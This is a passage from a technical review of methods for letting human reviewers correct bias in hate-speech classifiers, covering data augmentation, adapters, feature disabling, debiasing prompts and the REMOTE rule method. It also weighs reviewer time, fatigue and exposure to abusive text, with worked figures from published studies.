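Copies of hateful texts weaken the association only indirectly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training texts contain "Muslim", and 85 of those 100 are hateful, compared with 90 of the other 900. A text with the word is 8.5 times as likely to be hateful as one without it (85% against 10%). If a reviewer marks "Muslim" in 40 hateful texts and the program adds three copies of each without the word, 210 of the 1,020 texts without the word are hateful, or 21%. The ratio drops to about 4, but 85% of the texts with "Muslim" are still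 hateful. Only harmless texts that contain the word can lower that share. CAIPI does not create them when the classifier wrongly flags "As a Muslim woman, I agree", because the reviewer then corrects the label and marks no words.

Swapping group names in both hateful and harmless texts avoids this gap. Wang and colleagues tested this, choosing the words to swap from a fixed vocabulary instead of a reviewer's marks. Individual unfairness fell for every classifier they trained, on both datasets and for race, gender and religion. For BERT, on news site comments that mention race, it fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the disparity in missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5. A classifier trained on the swapped texts learns to give the same answer whichever group a sentence names. Real comments about different groups also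 differ in other ways, so treating sentences alike when only the group name differs does not guarantee equal error rates.

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on the same two newsgroups, with a program in place of the reviewer. The program marked every wrongly highlighted word without error, using a list of relevant words that an automatic method had selected from the vocabulary, about a fifth of the total. They made the copies with an older method by Zaidan and colleagues instead of simple replacement. Throughout the test, the explanations of a logistic regression matched the list better with corrections than without.

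This result shows that a classifier can learn corrections from altered copies, but it provides little evidence about bias. Selection methods of this kind normally keep words that predict the label well in the available data, so they could treat the name of a frequent atheist poster as relevant. Real reviewers also overlook words and disagree with each other. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight in training when the marks come from non-experts.

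Their image experiments measure accuracy more clearly. They ran the same kind of test as Ross and colleagues on pictures of clothing, where a square in the corner indicates the label only in the training images. An uncorrected network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomly shaded square raised this to 82%, and adding several copies raised it slightly above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. Editing the data can work as well as a penalty when the marked part is irrelevant in every example and someone has corrected all of them.

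The effect of corrections also depends on the type of classifier. Two rules sort the small images from Ross and colleagues equally well. On these images, corrections clearly moved a classifier that sets most weights to zero towards the chosen rule. They had little effect on a similar classifier that spreads its weight over many features, because it could fit the copies and still use both rules.

### Training added layers on the feedback

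IFAN, the review tool that Mosca and colleagues built, inserts a small extra layer, called an adapter, at each block of a language model and trains only the adapters on the feedback. Updates take little computation because the original weights stay fixed, and a developer who dislikes the result can disable the adapters to return to the old model.

In their test on posts about Jews, three people reviewed the 24 misclassified posts, and the tool saved the phrases whose highlighting they changed. This gave 40 phrases, which the researchers repeated to make 120 training examples. The adapters learned from these short phrases instead of from target importance scores. If "jews" becomes a training text with the label "non-toxic", the model learns that the word alone is harmless, but not how much it should count in a longer sentence.

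The researchers trained the adapters either on the feedback alone or on the feedback mixed with 500 original posts, half of them toxic. They also compared feedback on the model's most confident errors with feedback on its least confident ones.

| Feedback on | Original posts added | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision on posts about Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
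| Most confident errors | 0 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Most confident errors | 500 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Least confident errors | 0 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Least confident errors | 500 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Training on feedback about confident errors alone ruined the classifier. The adapters probably have to change a great deal to reverse a prediction made with a probability of 0.9, and nothing in the 120 examples stops them from changing other predictions. Keeping the other weights fixed does not prevent this, because every text still passes through the adapters. Adding ordinary posts to the training data solves the problem, because any drop in accuracy on them increases the training loss. The least confident errors needed only a small change, which is consistent with the much smaller drop in F1 after training on them.

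A small rise in precision, from 0.95 to 0.97, could mean a larger change in the false positive rate. Suppose 850 of 1,000 posts about Jews are toxic and the classifier finds 680 of them. At a precision of 0.95, it also flags 36 of the 150 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 24%. At 0.97, it flags 21, or 14%. Mosca and colleagues do not report this rate or the recall for the group, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

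The evidence from Mosca and colleagues is also limited in other ways. Their BERT has two layers and represents each word with 128 numbers, whereas the standard version has twelve layers and uses 768. They report one result per setting and don't include a model whose adapters were trained only on the 500 original posts, so extra training may explain part of the gain. With a larger model, BLOOM, feedback raised F1 on posts about Jews from 0.48 to 0.53, but recall on all posts fell from 0.70 to 0.58. They also say that their experiments show no clear trend for the best amount of feedback or the best mixture.

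### Switching off internal features

A reviewer can also judge parts of the network instead of single texts. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used a convolutional network, an older design that scans a text for short phrases. The network has 30 internal features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two, three or four words. A feature's value for a text is its strongest response anywhere in that text. A final layer turns the 30 values into a probability for each label.

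For every feature, the tool draws a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it, with stronger phrases in larger type. Ten crowd workers look at each cloud and choose the label it fits, or "it could be either". If the majority does not choose the label that the network uses the feature for, the tool disables the feature. The probabilities are then

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

f is the list of 30 feature values, W contains the weight between each feature and each label, and b is a constant for each label. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Q is a grid of the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. At first Q contains only ones, which leaves W unchanged. Disabling a feature sets its column in Q to 0.

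Suppose one feature responds to "these women" with a value of 2 and has a weight of 1.5 towards "abusive". It adds 3 to the score for that label, whether the comment is harmless or abusive. If its entry in Q is 0, the feature adds nothing to any comment's score. The tool then retrains the final layer on the original data without changing the features.

In a first test, the workers were good at telling useful features from poor ones. The researchers trained a network on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be bad, and ranked the features by the workers' answers. Macro F1, which combines the F1 of both labels, was 0.732 with all features. It fell to 0.676 when the ten highest-ranked features were removed and rose to 0.743 when the ten lowest-ranked were removed.

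The researchers then used the method against gender bias. One classifier predicted from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Another detected abuse in the Twitter dataset with many sexist tweets. The researchers instructed the workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either label. The workers left many features on because these responded to gender words together with legitimate ones, as in "his surgical expertise". One annotator therefore went through the word clouds again and disabled every feature whose main phrases included a gender word. The table gives averages over three networks.

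| Task | Who chose the features | Features disabled | False positive rate difference | Same measure for missed cases | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive tweets | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive tweets | Crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
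| Abusive tweets | One strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On biographies, the workers' choices cut both measures of bias by a third or more with little loss of performance. On abusive tweets, the false positive rate difference rose by more than the usual variation between networks. The workers had kept features for phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention a gender. The difference probably rose because the final layer, retrained on the same biased tweets without the disabled features, gave these more weight.

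The strict policy reversed it, but the remaining improvement over the original classifier (0.232 to 0.205) is no larger than the variation between networks, and macro F1 dropped by four points. On Wikipedia comments, the false positive rate difference stayed about the same. A rule against every feature with a gender word is also effectively a sensitive-word list, applied to features instead of texts, and the annotator did not have to judge whether the network used the word wrongly.

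FIND did better on the problem that Ribeiro and colleagues had studied. Workers disabled about 14 of 30 features in a network trained on the two newsgroups. Many of these features responded to names such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. People seem to recognise a bad feature easily when all its phrases are irrelevant. They have much more trouble when a feature mixes relevant and irrelevant phrases, because they can only keep or disable all of it.

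The method also depends on a network whose features people can interpret. With a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, disabling the features that workers rated in the middle reduced macro F1 on restaurant reviews more than disabling those they rated highest. The word clouds apparently did not show accurately what the features did. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer, too many for people to review this way. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling its attention heads instead, which control how much the other words affect each word's representation, but they did not test this.

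### Writing the correction into the instructions

Someone who uses a prompted language model as a classifier can state in the prompt what it should not rely on. Wang and colleagues tested this with three small open models, which received a definition of toxicity and answered yes or no for each comment. In one version of the prompt, they added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes or biases about the attribute being tested (race, gender or religion). The table shows the results for religion on comments from news sites, without and with the instruction.

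| Model | Accuracy | Disparity in false positive rates | Disparity in missed toxic comments | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3 → 78.1 | 36.8 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.5 → 80.5 | 21.1 → 4.7 | 5.2 → 5.1 | 3.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 → 73.9 | 42.1 → 28.6 | 3.0 → 7.5 | 4.7 → 3.2 |

A one-sentence instruction, without any training, lowered the disparity of Qwen3-4B below the trained BERT classifier's 5.8 points. Individual unfairness fell in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and type of bias. An instruction like this is an obvious first step for a site that already uses such a model.

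Part of the gain may come from the models flagging fewer comments in general. On a second dataset, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on comments about religion rose from 77.3% to 89.3%, and its disparity in false positive rates fell from 17.4 to 3.1 points. But its disparity in missed toxic comments rose from 5.9 to 26.7 points, and Llama's rose from 8.3 to 36.4. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 200 comments per religion, but the pattern resembles Chance and Chang's finding that ShieldGemma became more lenient in general when they told it that reclaimed slurs are not a violation.

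The wording of the instruction makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues told the models to imagine a world without bias, individual unfairness for race and gender rose in two of the three. Adding one toxic and one harmless example for each group helped Llama but made both Qwen models more unfair on the comments from news sites. A developer therefore has to test each instruction on each model, for example by swapping the groups in a set of comments. Asking the model whether stereotypes influenced its predictions can't replace this test. Qwen3-4B answered yes for 86 of its 4,000 predictions on comments about race, and swapping the group changed those 86 less than it changed the rest.

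Results are less encouraging for another task, working out which person a sentence refers to. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several debiasing prompts on language models doing this task, and none consistently kept the models' existing biases out of their answers. In a 2026 experiment on hate speech detection, Wang and Song found that two models still missed hate against women when the definition they were given named sex as a protected characteristic.

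These instructions name a type of bias rather than a word a reviewer has marked. An instruction closer to a reviewer's correction would be "The name of a religion is not in itself a reason to flag a comment", perhaps with the wrongly flagged comment as an example. It could also say that the name still matters when the comment attacks the group, an exception that a single target score cannot express. None of these studies tested such an instruction for ordinary identity terms.

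People do write such instructions when they have the chance. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person made one filter by labelling comments, one by writing keyword rules and one by writing prompts for GPT-4. They could see which comments their rules and prompts removed. The prompts gave the best results overall because they caught more of the comments that people wanted to remove. Precision was similar for all three methods, so prompts were no better at sparing comments that people wanted to keep.

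People struggled to improve a prompt after the first attempt. They had fifteen minutes, but precision and recall often stopped rising within five. Many then pasted misclassified comments into the prompt as examples or wrote prompts that looked like keyword rules. The filters reflected personal taste, and the researchers did not measure bias against groups. But a reviewer who writes a prompt to correct an overreaction to "Muslim" would face the same difficulty, because the prompt has to describe in general terms an error the reviewer has seen in a few comments.

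## Human time per correction, and how many texts one correction reaches

A prompt applies to every comment a site checks, so the time spent writing a good one helps with many comments. Marking one highlighted word takes a moment but may change how the model treats only one text. To judge whether human review is worth the time, a developer has to know how long a correction takes, how many texts it reaches, and for how many of them it is right.

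### Two kinds of precision

Precision usually describes a classifier's flags, but corrections can also be precise or imprecise, in two ways. One is how often the model had really misused the word that the penalty now suppresses:

Correction precision = penalised occurrences that the model misused ÷ all penalised occurrences

The other is how much real hate speech the classifier stops finding:

Detection loss = recall before the correction − recall after it

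Suppose a reviewer sets the target for "Muslim" to 0 in all 100 training texts that contain it. The model relied too much on the word in 60 of them, but in the other 40 the group's name is rightly part of the reason for the label, so correction precision is 60%. Suppose also that 85 of the texts are hateful, and that the model finds 80 of these before the correction and 72 after. Recall then falls from 94% to 85%, a detection loss of 9 points.

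Correction precision and detection loss do not always change together. The 40 mistaken penalties cause no detection loss if words such as "terrorists" and "deported" are enough to flag the same texts. Detection can also fall when every penalty was justified, because training on the marked texts changes the model's predictions for others. Measuring correction precision requires people to judge a sample of the penalised words in context, whereas measuring detection loss requires only labelled test texts. This is probably why studies usually report only changes in detection, mostly as F1.

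### One occurrence, every occurrence or a pattern

In the single-text view of XMD, a mark sets a target for one word in one text. Correction precision should be high because the reviewer has read the sentence, but the correction reaches only that text. If 500 training texts contain "Muslim" and the reviewer has time for 50, the model still learns the old association from the other 450.

One click on a word in XMD's ranking sets that word's target in all 500 texts at once. The reviewer is unlikely to read them all, so the precision of the correction depends on how consistently the word is used. Precision is close to 100% for "football" in a dataset of abusive tweets and much lower for "Muslim".

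A reviewer can also describe a pattern, such as an identity term in a sentence without an insult. The correction then reaches texts the reviewer has never seen but leaves out those where the word matters. *Clarify* (2024) presents a method that lets non-experts correct a model's broad misconceptions by describing them in ordinary language, and reports that concepts suit non-experts because people tend to break down and communicate knowledge as concepts. As with "remove" marks in XMD, users tell the model what not to learn. However, a program then has to identify the texts the description covers, and its mistakes lower correction precision even when the reviewer was right.

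### How REMOTE applies a reviewer's rule to other texts

*Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how well such a program works. Its method, REMOTE, corrects a classifier trained on posts from one source so that it works on another site, without the original training data. In the hate speech experiments, one classifier was trained on the tweets in HatEval and another on Stormfront posts. The researchers corrected both for Gab, using 22,132 Gab posts without their labels.

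Three graduate students in computer science reviewed random Gab posts. For each post, one student first decided whether it was hateful, then looked at the model's prediction and at highlighting based on sampling and occlusion. If the highlighting did not fit the student's own reading, the student wrote a rule. The other two students checked each rule, and all three agreed fully more than 90% of the time.

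A rule names words, describes them and specifies how they relate to each other. For example, a model for film reviews gave too little weight to "distressing" in "They prove more distressing than attractive" and classified the sentence as positive. In the rule written for this sentence, X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive". X is a negative word, Z is a positive one, and the three follow each other directly. The label is "negative", and the suggested correction is to raise the importance of X. A program called a parser translates the rule into logical conditions that a computer can check. The parser translated about 85% of the rules correctly at first, and the researchers extended its vocabulary until it handled all of them. It then translated 92.2% of 116 new rules correctly without any changes.

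Another program then searches the unlabelled posts for the same pattern. Strict matching accepts only posts that meet the rule's conditions exactly. Loose matching also accepts words with a similar meaning, so the rule above covers "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". It is also lenient about distance. If the rule allows r words between two terms and a post has d, with d larger than r, the condition scores

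z = 1 − ¼ × ((d − r) ÷ (r + 1))²

or 0 if the result is negative. When a rule requires two conditions, their combined score is z₁ + z₂ − 1, again with a minimum of 0. For example, if a rule allows two words and a post has four, the distance scores 0.89. Together with a score of 0.80 for another condition, this gives 0.69. The post would count as a match for the HatEval model, where the researchers set the threshold at 0.55, but not for the Stormfront model, where they set it at 0.70.

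### The penalty on word interactions

Each matching post receives the rule's label and its advice about importance scores. REMOTE then trains the model with

L = L′ + α × [Σ (s(w) − t(w))² + Σ (i(w, v) − t(w, v))²]

L′ is the classification loss for the labels that the rules assign. The first sum is the usual explanation penalty with squared distance. The second does the same for i(w, v), the interaction between words w and v, with a target of 0 if the reviewer wants it lower and 1 if the reviewer wants it higher. The interaction is the change in one word's importance when the other word disappears:

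i(w, v) = s(w) − s(w with v masked)

With occlusion scores, this equals the interaction between "hate" and "women" calculated earlier from four versions of a sentence.

The formula makes it possible to tell a model that "women" should count only when it appears with "hate", but the right marks are not the obvious ones. Rearranging it gives

s(w with v masked) = s(w) − i(w, v)

If the reviewer raises both the importance of "women" and its interaction with "hate" to 1 in "I hate women", the score of "women" without "hate" becomes 1 − 1 = 0, which is what the reviewer wants. Lowering the importance of "women" to 0 and raising the interaction to 1 would make that score −1, so the model would treat any mention of women as a sign that a text is harmless. A reviewer worried about the model overreacting to "women" could easily choose the second combination.

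### How often the rules fit other posts

The table shows how much text the students reviewed and how many texts their rules matched. Label precision is the share of matching texts for which the rule's label agrees with the dataset's. The last column is for a model trained on music reviews and corrected for film reviews.

| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
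| Review time | 80 min | 94 min | 15 min |
| Texts read | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Rules written | 34 (16%) | 40 (14%) | 29 (62%) |
| Strict matches | 329 | 237 | 1,308 |
| Label precision, strict | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Loose matches | 370 | 278 | 1,737 |
| Label precision, loose | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

With strict matching, a rule from the first experiment reached about ten posts, far more than the one text reached by a single mark, but all 34 rules together covered only 1.5% of the Gab posts. Rules for film reviews reached 45 texts each and were nearly always right. Different reviewers use similar words to praise or criticise films, whereas hateful posts may be harder to describe with a general pattern.

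Loose matching found 41 more posts than strict matching, but only about nine of them had the right label. Strict matching found 329 posts with a precision of 0.75, so about 247 had the right label. Loose matching found 370 with a precision of 0.69, so about 256 did.

Label precision is only a proxy for correction precision, because a rule can give a post the right label and the wrong advice about a word, or the reverse. Some of the labels counted as wrong may also result from the students using a broader definition of hate speech than the dataset does, and not from bad matching. The researchers kept only rules that label a post hateful, so if each rule came from a different post, the students must have considered about 16% of the posts hateful. In the dataset, only about 9% are.

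### What the rules did to detection and bias

Yao and colleagues corrected two language models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design. The table gives F1 on Gab posts and the false positive rate difference (FPRD), in percentage points, on the template sentences by Dixon and colleagues. "Ordinary labels" means that annotators spent the same time labelling random Gab posts, without explanations.

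| Source of the model | Correction | BERT-Large: F1 | BERT-Large: FPRD | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | None | 31.4 | 124.3 | 30.9 | 61.6 |
| HatEval | Ordinary labels | 40.7 | 175.1 | 40.8 | 185.2 |
| HatEval | Penalty only | 37.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 15.9 |
| HatEval | Penalty and strict labels | 46.1 | 15.3 | 44.7 | 97.8 |
| HatEval | Penalty and loose labels | 47.4 | 11.2 | 44.0 | 8.6 |
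| Stormfront | None | 41.9 | 17.1 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Stormfront | Ordinary labels | 45.0 | 24.3 | 40.3 | 20.7 |
| Stormfront | Penalty only | 45.7 | 0.5 | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Stormfront | Penalty and strict labels | 52.2 | 10.0 | 50.1 | 77.5 |
| Stormfront | Penalty and loose labels | 51.6 | 17.8 | 49.6 | 19.2 |

The full method, with the penalty and strict labels, raised F1 on Gab by 10 to 15 points every time, clearly more than ordinary labels did. A BERT-Large model trained on the true labels of all 22,132 posts reached an F1 of 52.5 from the HatEval starting point, but labelling those posts at 12 seconds each would take about 74 hours. The rules achieved 70% of that gain in 80 minutes.

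Some of this gain comes from training on more hateful posts, rather than from correcting what the model relied on. The 394 posts with ordinary labels would include only about 36 hateful ones, while the rules found about 247. A classifier that has seen few hateful posts from Gab will learn a lot from 200 more, regardless of any change in its importance scores. With the penalty alone, F1 rose by 1 to 10 points.

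The effect on bias is far less consistent. For BERT-Large on HatEval, the false positive rate difference fell from 124.3 to 15.3, or from about 2.5 points per term to 0.3 over some 50 identity terms. For RoBERTa, the same method raised it from 61.6 to 97.8, and it also rose for RoBERTa on Stormfront. The penalty alone lowered it in all four cases, so the labels seem to have caused the increases.

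A likely explanation is that the false positive rate difference varies greatly from one training run to the next. The researchers report the variation over three runs for F1 but not for this difference, and they chose all settings by F1. With a smaller version of BERT, replacing sampling and occlusion with integrated gradients raised the difference from 49.0 to 129.5 for the HatEval model but lowered it from 34.6 to 12.8 for the Stormfront model. Labeling errors seem a less likely explanation. About 82 of the strict matches were harmless posts labeled "hateful", which could strengthen the association between identity terms and hate, but loose matching produced about 114 such errors, and the difference for RoBERTa with those labels was only 8.6.

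The rules also reduced detection on some of the original sites. F1 on Stormfront fell from 59.5 to 49.0 for BERT-Large but stayed the same for RoBERTa. The HatEval models lost 1.7 and 5.2 points. These losses matter to a developer who uses the same model on several sites rather than only on Gab.

Yao and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on the smaller BERT, using the penalty without any labels.

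| Rules used for the penalty | HatEval: F1 | HatEval: FPRD | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 | 16.0 |
| Importance scores only | 36.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 7.2 |
| Interactions only | 31.8 | 170.7 | 43.2 | 8.5 |
| Importance scores and interactions | 39.9 | 56.2 | 45.7 | 12.6 |
| Rules from harmless posts instead | 32.1 | 175.3 | 43.2 | 9.0 |

Penalising both interactions and importance scores gave a slightly higher F1, but penalising importance scores alone gave the lowest bias. One reason may be that few rules used interactions. Of the 370 loose matches, 291 had a target for only one word or one pair of words.

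The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to correct overreaction. It is the only result from rules about harmless posts; the others come from rules about hateful ones. These rules, which would cover a comment like "As a Muslim woman, I agree", increased the false positive rate difference by half for the HatEval model but nearly halved it for the Stormfront model. The evidence for REMOTE is therefore weakest for harmless posts, the ones that overreaction wrongly flags.

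### The time for one correction

Yao and colleagues timed each step on hate speech. A student needed an average of 12 seconds to label a post, 5 seconds to inspect the highlighting and 25 seconds to write a rule. The first two steps apply to every post, and the third only to the 16% that led to a rule:

time per post = 12 + 5 + 0.16 × 25 = 21 seconds

time per correction = 21 ÷ 0.16 = 131 seconds

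At this rate, 212 posts would take 74 minutes, and the reported total is 80 minutes. For the Stormfront model, the same step times give 97 minutes, and the reported total is 94. The estimates are close enough for planning. Both reported totals work out to 141 seconds per correction, which cost about 80 cents at the students' wage of 20 dollars an hour.

Of the 131 seconds each correction takes, the reviewer spends only 25 writing the rule. The rest goes to reading, mostly posts in which the reviewer finds nothing to correct. Choosing posts that are more likely to need a correction would therefore save more time than improving the form for writing rules. If twice as many posts led to a correction, the time per correction would fall to 78 seconds, whereas halving the writing time would only reduce it to 119. If the posts already had reliable labels and the reviewer could skip labeling them,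 a correction would take 56 seconds.

By the same calculation, each correction takes longer as a model improves, because reviewers must read more posts to find a fault. If only 5% of posts reveal one, each correction takes 365 seconds, or about six minutes. The HatEval and Stormfront models were applied to Gab posts, which differed greatly from their training data, and made many mistakes. A site that reviews a classifier trained on its own comments should expect to find fewer faults per post.

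The step times don't include the checks by the other two students. If each check took 20 seconds, each correction would take 40 seconds longer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that measured the efficiency of the whole process, from computing explanations to collecting feedback and retraining. REMOTE's computing time is modest, at 50 seconds per training iteration with the penalty and 30 seconds without it.

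The time per correction is much lower when divided among all the posts a rule reaches. Eighty minutes for 329 strict matches is about 15 seconds per post, slightly more than labelling one takes. A fixed list probably takes even less time per text. A developer who needs 18 seconds to judge a word could go through 100 candidates in half an hour to find the 25 that Kennedy and colleagues used, and each would apply to every text that contains it. Writing rules is worth the time only where a word needs different treatment in different sentences.

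### Marking words with and without the model's explanation

Reviewers may work faster when they start from highlighted words than from unmarked text. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking two graduate students to annotate 50 texts. The students corrected a model's highlighting in XMD, while in traditional labelling they judged the importance of every word without a model. They never saw the same text twice, so familiarity could not speed them up. A text took about 60 seconds in XMD and 110 seconds with traditional labelling.

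In one hour, two people could thus annotate about 120 texts in XMD, compared with 65 by hand. To estimate the effect on accuracy, Lee and colleagues simulated different amounts of annotation time. Both methods improved on a model trained without marks, and XMD's advantage was clearest with less than an hour of work, especially on texts from other sources. But the simulation used only the students' speed, not their marks, so any mistakes they made did not affect the result.

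Two people and 50 texts are too few for an exact figure, and the methods involve different tasks. Marking a few surprising words is less work than judging every word, but it leaves more room for error because reviewers tend to overlook words that the model should have used but did not. The test shows that correcting an explanation is quicker than writing one from scratch, but not that 60 seconds in XMD achieve more than 60 seconds of writing rules or choosing words for a list.

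Yao and colleagues' students were much faster on sentiment, taking 6 seconds to label a text and inspect the highlighting and 14 seconds for a rule. Such a large difference on a similar task suggests that times from one tool are a poor guide to times with another. Developers planning a review would get a better estimate by first timing their own reviewers on a small batch.

### How quickly more rules stop helping

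The first rules usually bring the largest gains. On the HatEval model, with the smaller BERT and strict labels, F1 on Gab rose from 29.5 to 45.6 with 10 randomly chosen rules. It reached 46.1 with 20 rules, 46.5 with 30 and 48.2 with all 34. The first 10 rules took about 24 minutes of review and brought 86% of the total improvement.

The Stormfront model did not follow this pattern. Its F1 rose from 42.1 without rules to 44.5 with 10, 47.0 with 20, 48.0 with 30 and 51.1 with 40, so the last 10 rules added more than the first 10. With the penalty alone, F1 barely rose after the first 20 rules (44.3 with 20, 44.6 with 40), so the later gains came mainly from the additional labels.

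A developer cannot know in advance which pattern to expect, and should stop adding rules when another batch no longer changes the result on separate test texts. Yao and colleagues report only F1 for these smaller sets of rules. The number of rules needed to reduce bias may be quite different, because one rule about Muslims can hardly correct an overreaction to the word "gay".

### Local fixes that do not improve the model

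A correction can be sensible for the text in front of the reviewer and still make the model worse. Wu, Weld and Heer studied this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) with 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each worked on a classifier trained on 400 film reviews. The tool showed them 56 words one at a time, each with examples from the reviews and the F1 the model would reach with and without that word. If they called a word irrelevant, the tool removed it and retrained the model before showing the next one.

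The work took 17 minutes, or about 18 seconds per word, and participants removed half of the words. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to calculate the scores they saw. It fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other reviews. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the model clearly did not improve on those reviews. The participants had adapted it to the 100 reviews, where changing one or two predictions is enough to move the score.

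They did this even though they mostly trusted their own judgment. In a related experiment with 100 crowd workers, the emotional tone of a word influenced decisions about three times as much as the reported change in F1. The machine learning practitioners weighed the two in almost the same way. Despite their common sense about words, their model ended up no better.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 sessions with different datasets, algorithms and strategies. On average, no strategy helped, including one that changed words until a misclassified document received the right label. Results were slightly positive for film reviews and slightly negative for tweets and spam emails.

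These experiments are a warning about method, not evidence against correcting bias. The 56 words best predicted the label, and most models do worse when they can no longer use such words. The test reviews also came from the same source as the training reviews. A classifier that overreacts to "Muslim" is more like the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", which did better on texts from elsewhere after such words were deleted.

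Corrections can still fit the classifier too closely to a small sample. If a tool shows reviewers after each mark that the classifier now flags fewer harmless comments, they will keep the marks that help on those comments. Reviewers who see statistics from the training data can also confirm a pattern that arose by chance, and the model then learns it from both the data and the correction. Developers can avoid this by testing each round of corrections on comments that no reviewer has seen. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also recommend checking that a new update does not undo the benefits of earlier ones.

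### Fatigue and frustration

People work faster as a session goes on. Participants in both of Wu and colleagues' experiments spent less time on each word as they went on. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found a similar drop over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. Part of the drop comes from practice, so a test with 25 texts per person would overstate the time needed for a longer review.

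Later in a session, speed may also be a sign of tiredness. The tweet study used only the first 50 tweets from each annotator, partly because the data contained possible signs of fatigue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment with five ways of asking people to label hateful and offensive tweets, reports results that suggest order and fatigue effects but does not yet test for them. So there is no good estimate of how much worse a reviewer's two-hundredth correction is than their twentieth. A developer could find out by showing some early texts again at the end of a session and comparing the marks.

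Explanations affect how people feel about the work. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 crowd workers each. Participants looked at 20 emails that a model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Only some saw the three most influential words. Participants could respond by correcting the label, by naming important words, or not at all.

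The model in the first experiment was right only about three quarters of the time. Of the people who saw its reasons but could not respond, 73% said using it would frustrate them, compared with 50% of those who saw no reasons. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The second experiment used a much better model, and people were less frustrated overall. However, asking them to name important words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust.

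Smith-Renner and colleagues never used the feedback to change the model, so these benefits came only from the chance to respond. Most participants still expected the model to improve, even when they had given no feedback. Reviewers who spend hours marking words and then see the same mistakes will probably lose patience. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite another study in which giving feedback lowered people's trust whether or not the system improved. They consider it safer to rely on developers and experts than on ordinary users, and advise showing reviewers what their corrections have changed.

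### Exposure to abusive text

Reviewers of a hate speech classifier have to read hate speech, which limits their work more strictly than time does. Research teams have set very different limits. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey and guide, relays advice to work no more than three hours a day and take regular breaks. *HarmPot* (2024) describes a project that allowed each annotator at most 200 texts a week, offered counselling and held a compulsory weekly meeting where annotators could talk about what they had read. *STEMTOX* (2025) limited annotation of toxic memes to 50 a day and added 15 minutes of daily well-being activities.

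At the speed of Yao and colleagues' students, a reviewer could read almost 480 posts in three hours, nearly ten times the limit for memes. Such a wide range suggests that the limits are sensible precautions rather than measured thresholds. Under the stricter limits, a review would take much longer. The 212 posts that the students read in 80 minutes exceed the weekly limit in *HarmPot*. At 50 posts a day, one person would need five days to read them and would write about eight rules a day.

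*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends letting annotators opt out and spreading difficult material across a team. Spreading it reduces how much abuse each person reads, but not the total. It also means more people have to learn the task, and their marks will differ more.

Software can soften the text, but some common methods would interfere with this task. *HateBuffer* (2025), a system for content moderators, hides which group a post attacks so that moderators who belong to that group feel less attacked. But a reviewer deciding whether the model should rely on "Muslim" needs to see that word. If the software hid the insults instead, the reviewer could see the identity term but couldn't judge whether the rest of the sentence justified a flag.

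The choice of texts has a larger effect on how much abuse reviewers read. A random sample of 212 Gab posts contains about 19 hateful ones by the dataset's labels, and a sample of flagged posts contains many more. The comments that the model flagged by mistake, which matter most for reducing overreaction, are harmless. If a site already has labels, or appeals from users whose comments it wrongly removed, its reviewers can start with those harmless comments and read little abuse.

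## Whether lower importance scores mean less bias

Reviewing explanations is worth the time only if lowering a word's importance score also makes the classifier fairer. An explanation penalty trains the model to give the marked words low scores, so low scores after training show only that the penalty worked. The classifier may still wrongly flag as many harmless comments about Muslims as before. REMOTE, for example, had mixed effects on fairness even though three people had checked every rule. A developer has to measure the bias itself to find out whether a correction reduced it.

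### A low score in an unfair model

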